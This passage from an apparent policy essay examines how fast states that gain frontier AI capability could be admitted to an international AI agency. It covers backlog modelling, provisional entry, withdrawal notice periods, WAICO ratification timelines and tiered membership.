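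| Month | States that have become capable | Still outside if the agency handles applications together | Still outside if it handles them one at a time | Still outside with provisional entry in 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 48 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 72 | 9 | 3 | 7 | 1 |

The backlog stays at three if the agency handles all applications at the same time, but keeps growing if each negotiation has to wait for the previous one. With provisional entry, the one state outside the agency in each row has only just become capable, and the agency's rules bind it three months later. For the next five months, no capable state is outside.

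When applications run in parallel, the average number of capable outsiders is the time entry takes divided by the interval between new builders. That is 3 with full entry and 0.375 (3 ÷ 8) with provisional entry. An incident-reporting system could work well with three states missing. An absolute ban would always be incomplete from month 8 with full entry, and would be incomplete three-eighths of the time even with provisional entry.

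The eight-month interval is an assumption rather than a forecast. No third state joined the United States and China at the frontier in 2026, and if a new state joined only every five years, a 24-month procedure might be fast enough. That procedure is clearly too slow for capability that spreads through downloads, because open models were only eight to ten months behind even on private benchmarks, where *How far behind are open models?* found the longest lags.

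Slow admission could also cause existing members to leave. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers an agreement among the NATO countries and China, with weaker developers still outside. One of these developers might acquire enough chips to match the members and start building a data centre. Finke recommends letting members withdraw with four months' notice, because the fastest completed frontier data centre took about four months to build. If a member gave notice on the day such a developer applied to join, it would be free of the agreement 20 months before a 24-month entry procedure ended.

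Finke includes the right to withdraw largely because outsiders might reach the frontier, and would leave it out if none could. Faster entry could therefore make it safe to ask members for a stronger commitment. Three months is also a reasonable target for provisional entry, given how long data centres take to build. If a state accepted the rules when it acquired the chips, the rules could bind it before even the fastest-built data centre was ready.

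### Faster ways in

Members could agree on what a state must do to join before they know which governments will benefit. Candidates would know what to prepare for, and members would find it harder to invent objections to a particular rival. The Nuclear Suppliers Group tried to write criteria for states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty after India and Pakistan had applied, when every proposed condition seemed to favour one of them.

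Criteria based on capability would need frequent revision. If the computation needed for the same result fell by a factor of three each year, a threshold set in computing operations would be nine times too high after two years. Criteria based on conduct would last longer, such as requiring a state to declare its large data centres, admit inspectors and pass a law against prohibited training. Members would still need to agree that the candidate had met the criteria, so setting them in advance would shorten the argument but not necessarily speed up ratification.

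Under provisional membership, a newcomer could accept inspections and limits at once, receive chips and information, and gain full voting rights later. In July 2026 eight governments signed the WAICO agreement within two days, according to the Beijing news site 千龙网 (Qianlong), in *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). Diplomats already posted to China signed for six of the eight. Ratification was much slower. Even China, the first to approve the agreement, took almost four months after signing, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

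Three months is therefore realistic for a signature, but WAICO requires almost nothing of its members. A state would need legal authority to let inspectors into private data centres before its parliament ratified the agreement, and it could get that authority by passing a law in advance. The agency could also withhold most of the chips until inspections began, so that a state would gain little by signing and then delaying.

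A trial period would let members learn more about an applicant before voting, which the simulations by Gray and colleagues assume they cannot do. A government could still behave well for a year and change its policy once it had a vote. The newcomer, in turn, might worry that the founders would keep it provisional indefinitely even if it obeyed their rules. To prevent that, full membership could begin automatically after a fixed period unless a large majority voted against it. No single member could then veto an applicant, as any member of the suppliers' group can, so the United States and China might resist the rule.

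Several AI bodies already let states take part at different levels. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counts 47 adherents to the OECD's recommendation on AI, including nine non-members of the OECD. The ten signatories of the San Francisco Declaration form an inner group within Pax Silica.

In these bodies, the outer group accepts general principles and the inner group accepts more specific commitments. This arrangement suits standards and information-sharing, because even a loosely committed state contributes something. It would not suit a limit that one outsider can defeat, because the least committed states would be free to break it. Every capable state would have to accept the limit, and the tiers could differ only in votes, benefits and administrative duties.

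The draft by Scher and colleagues comes close to this, with binding rules for all parties and a two-member Council. It could bind new states quickly because they would not need a seat first. But the most capable newcomers would have the strongest claim to a seat and the best chance of managing without the agency. Unless their tier offered a route to a vote by a set date, they might accept the limit only for as long as they needed the founders' chips.
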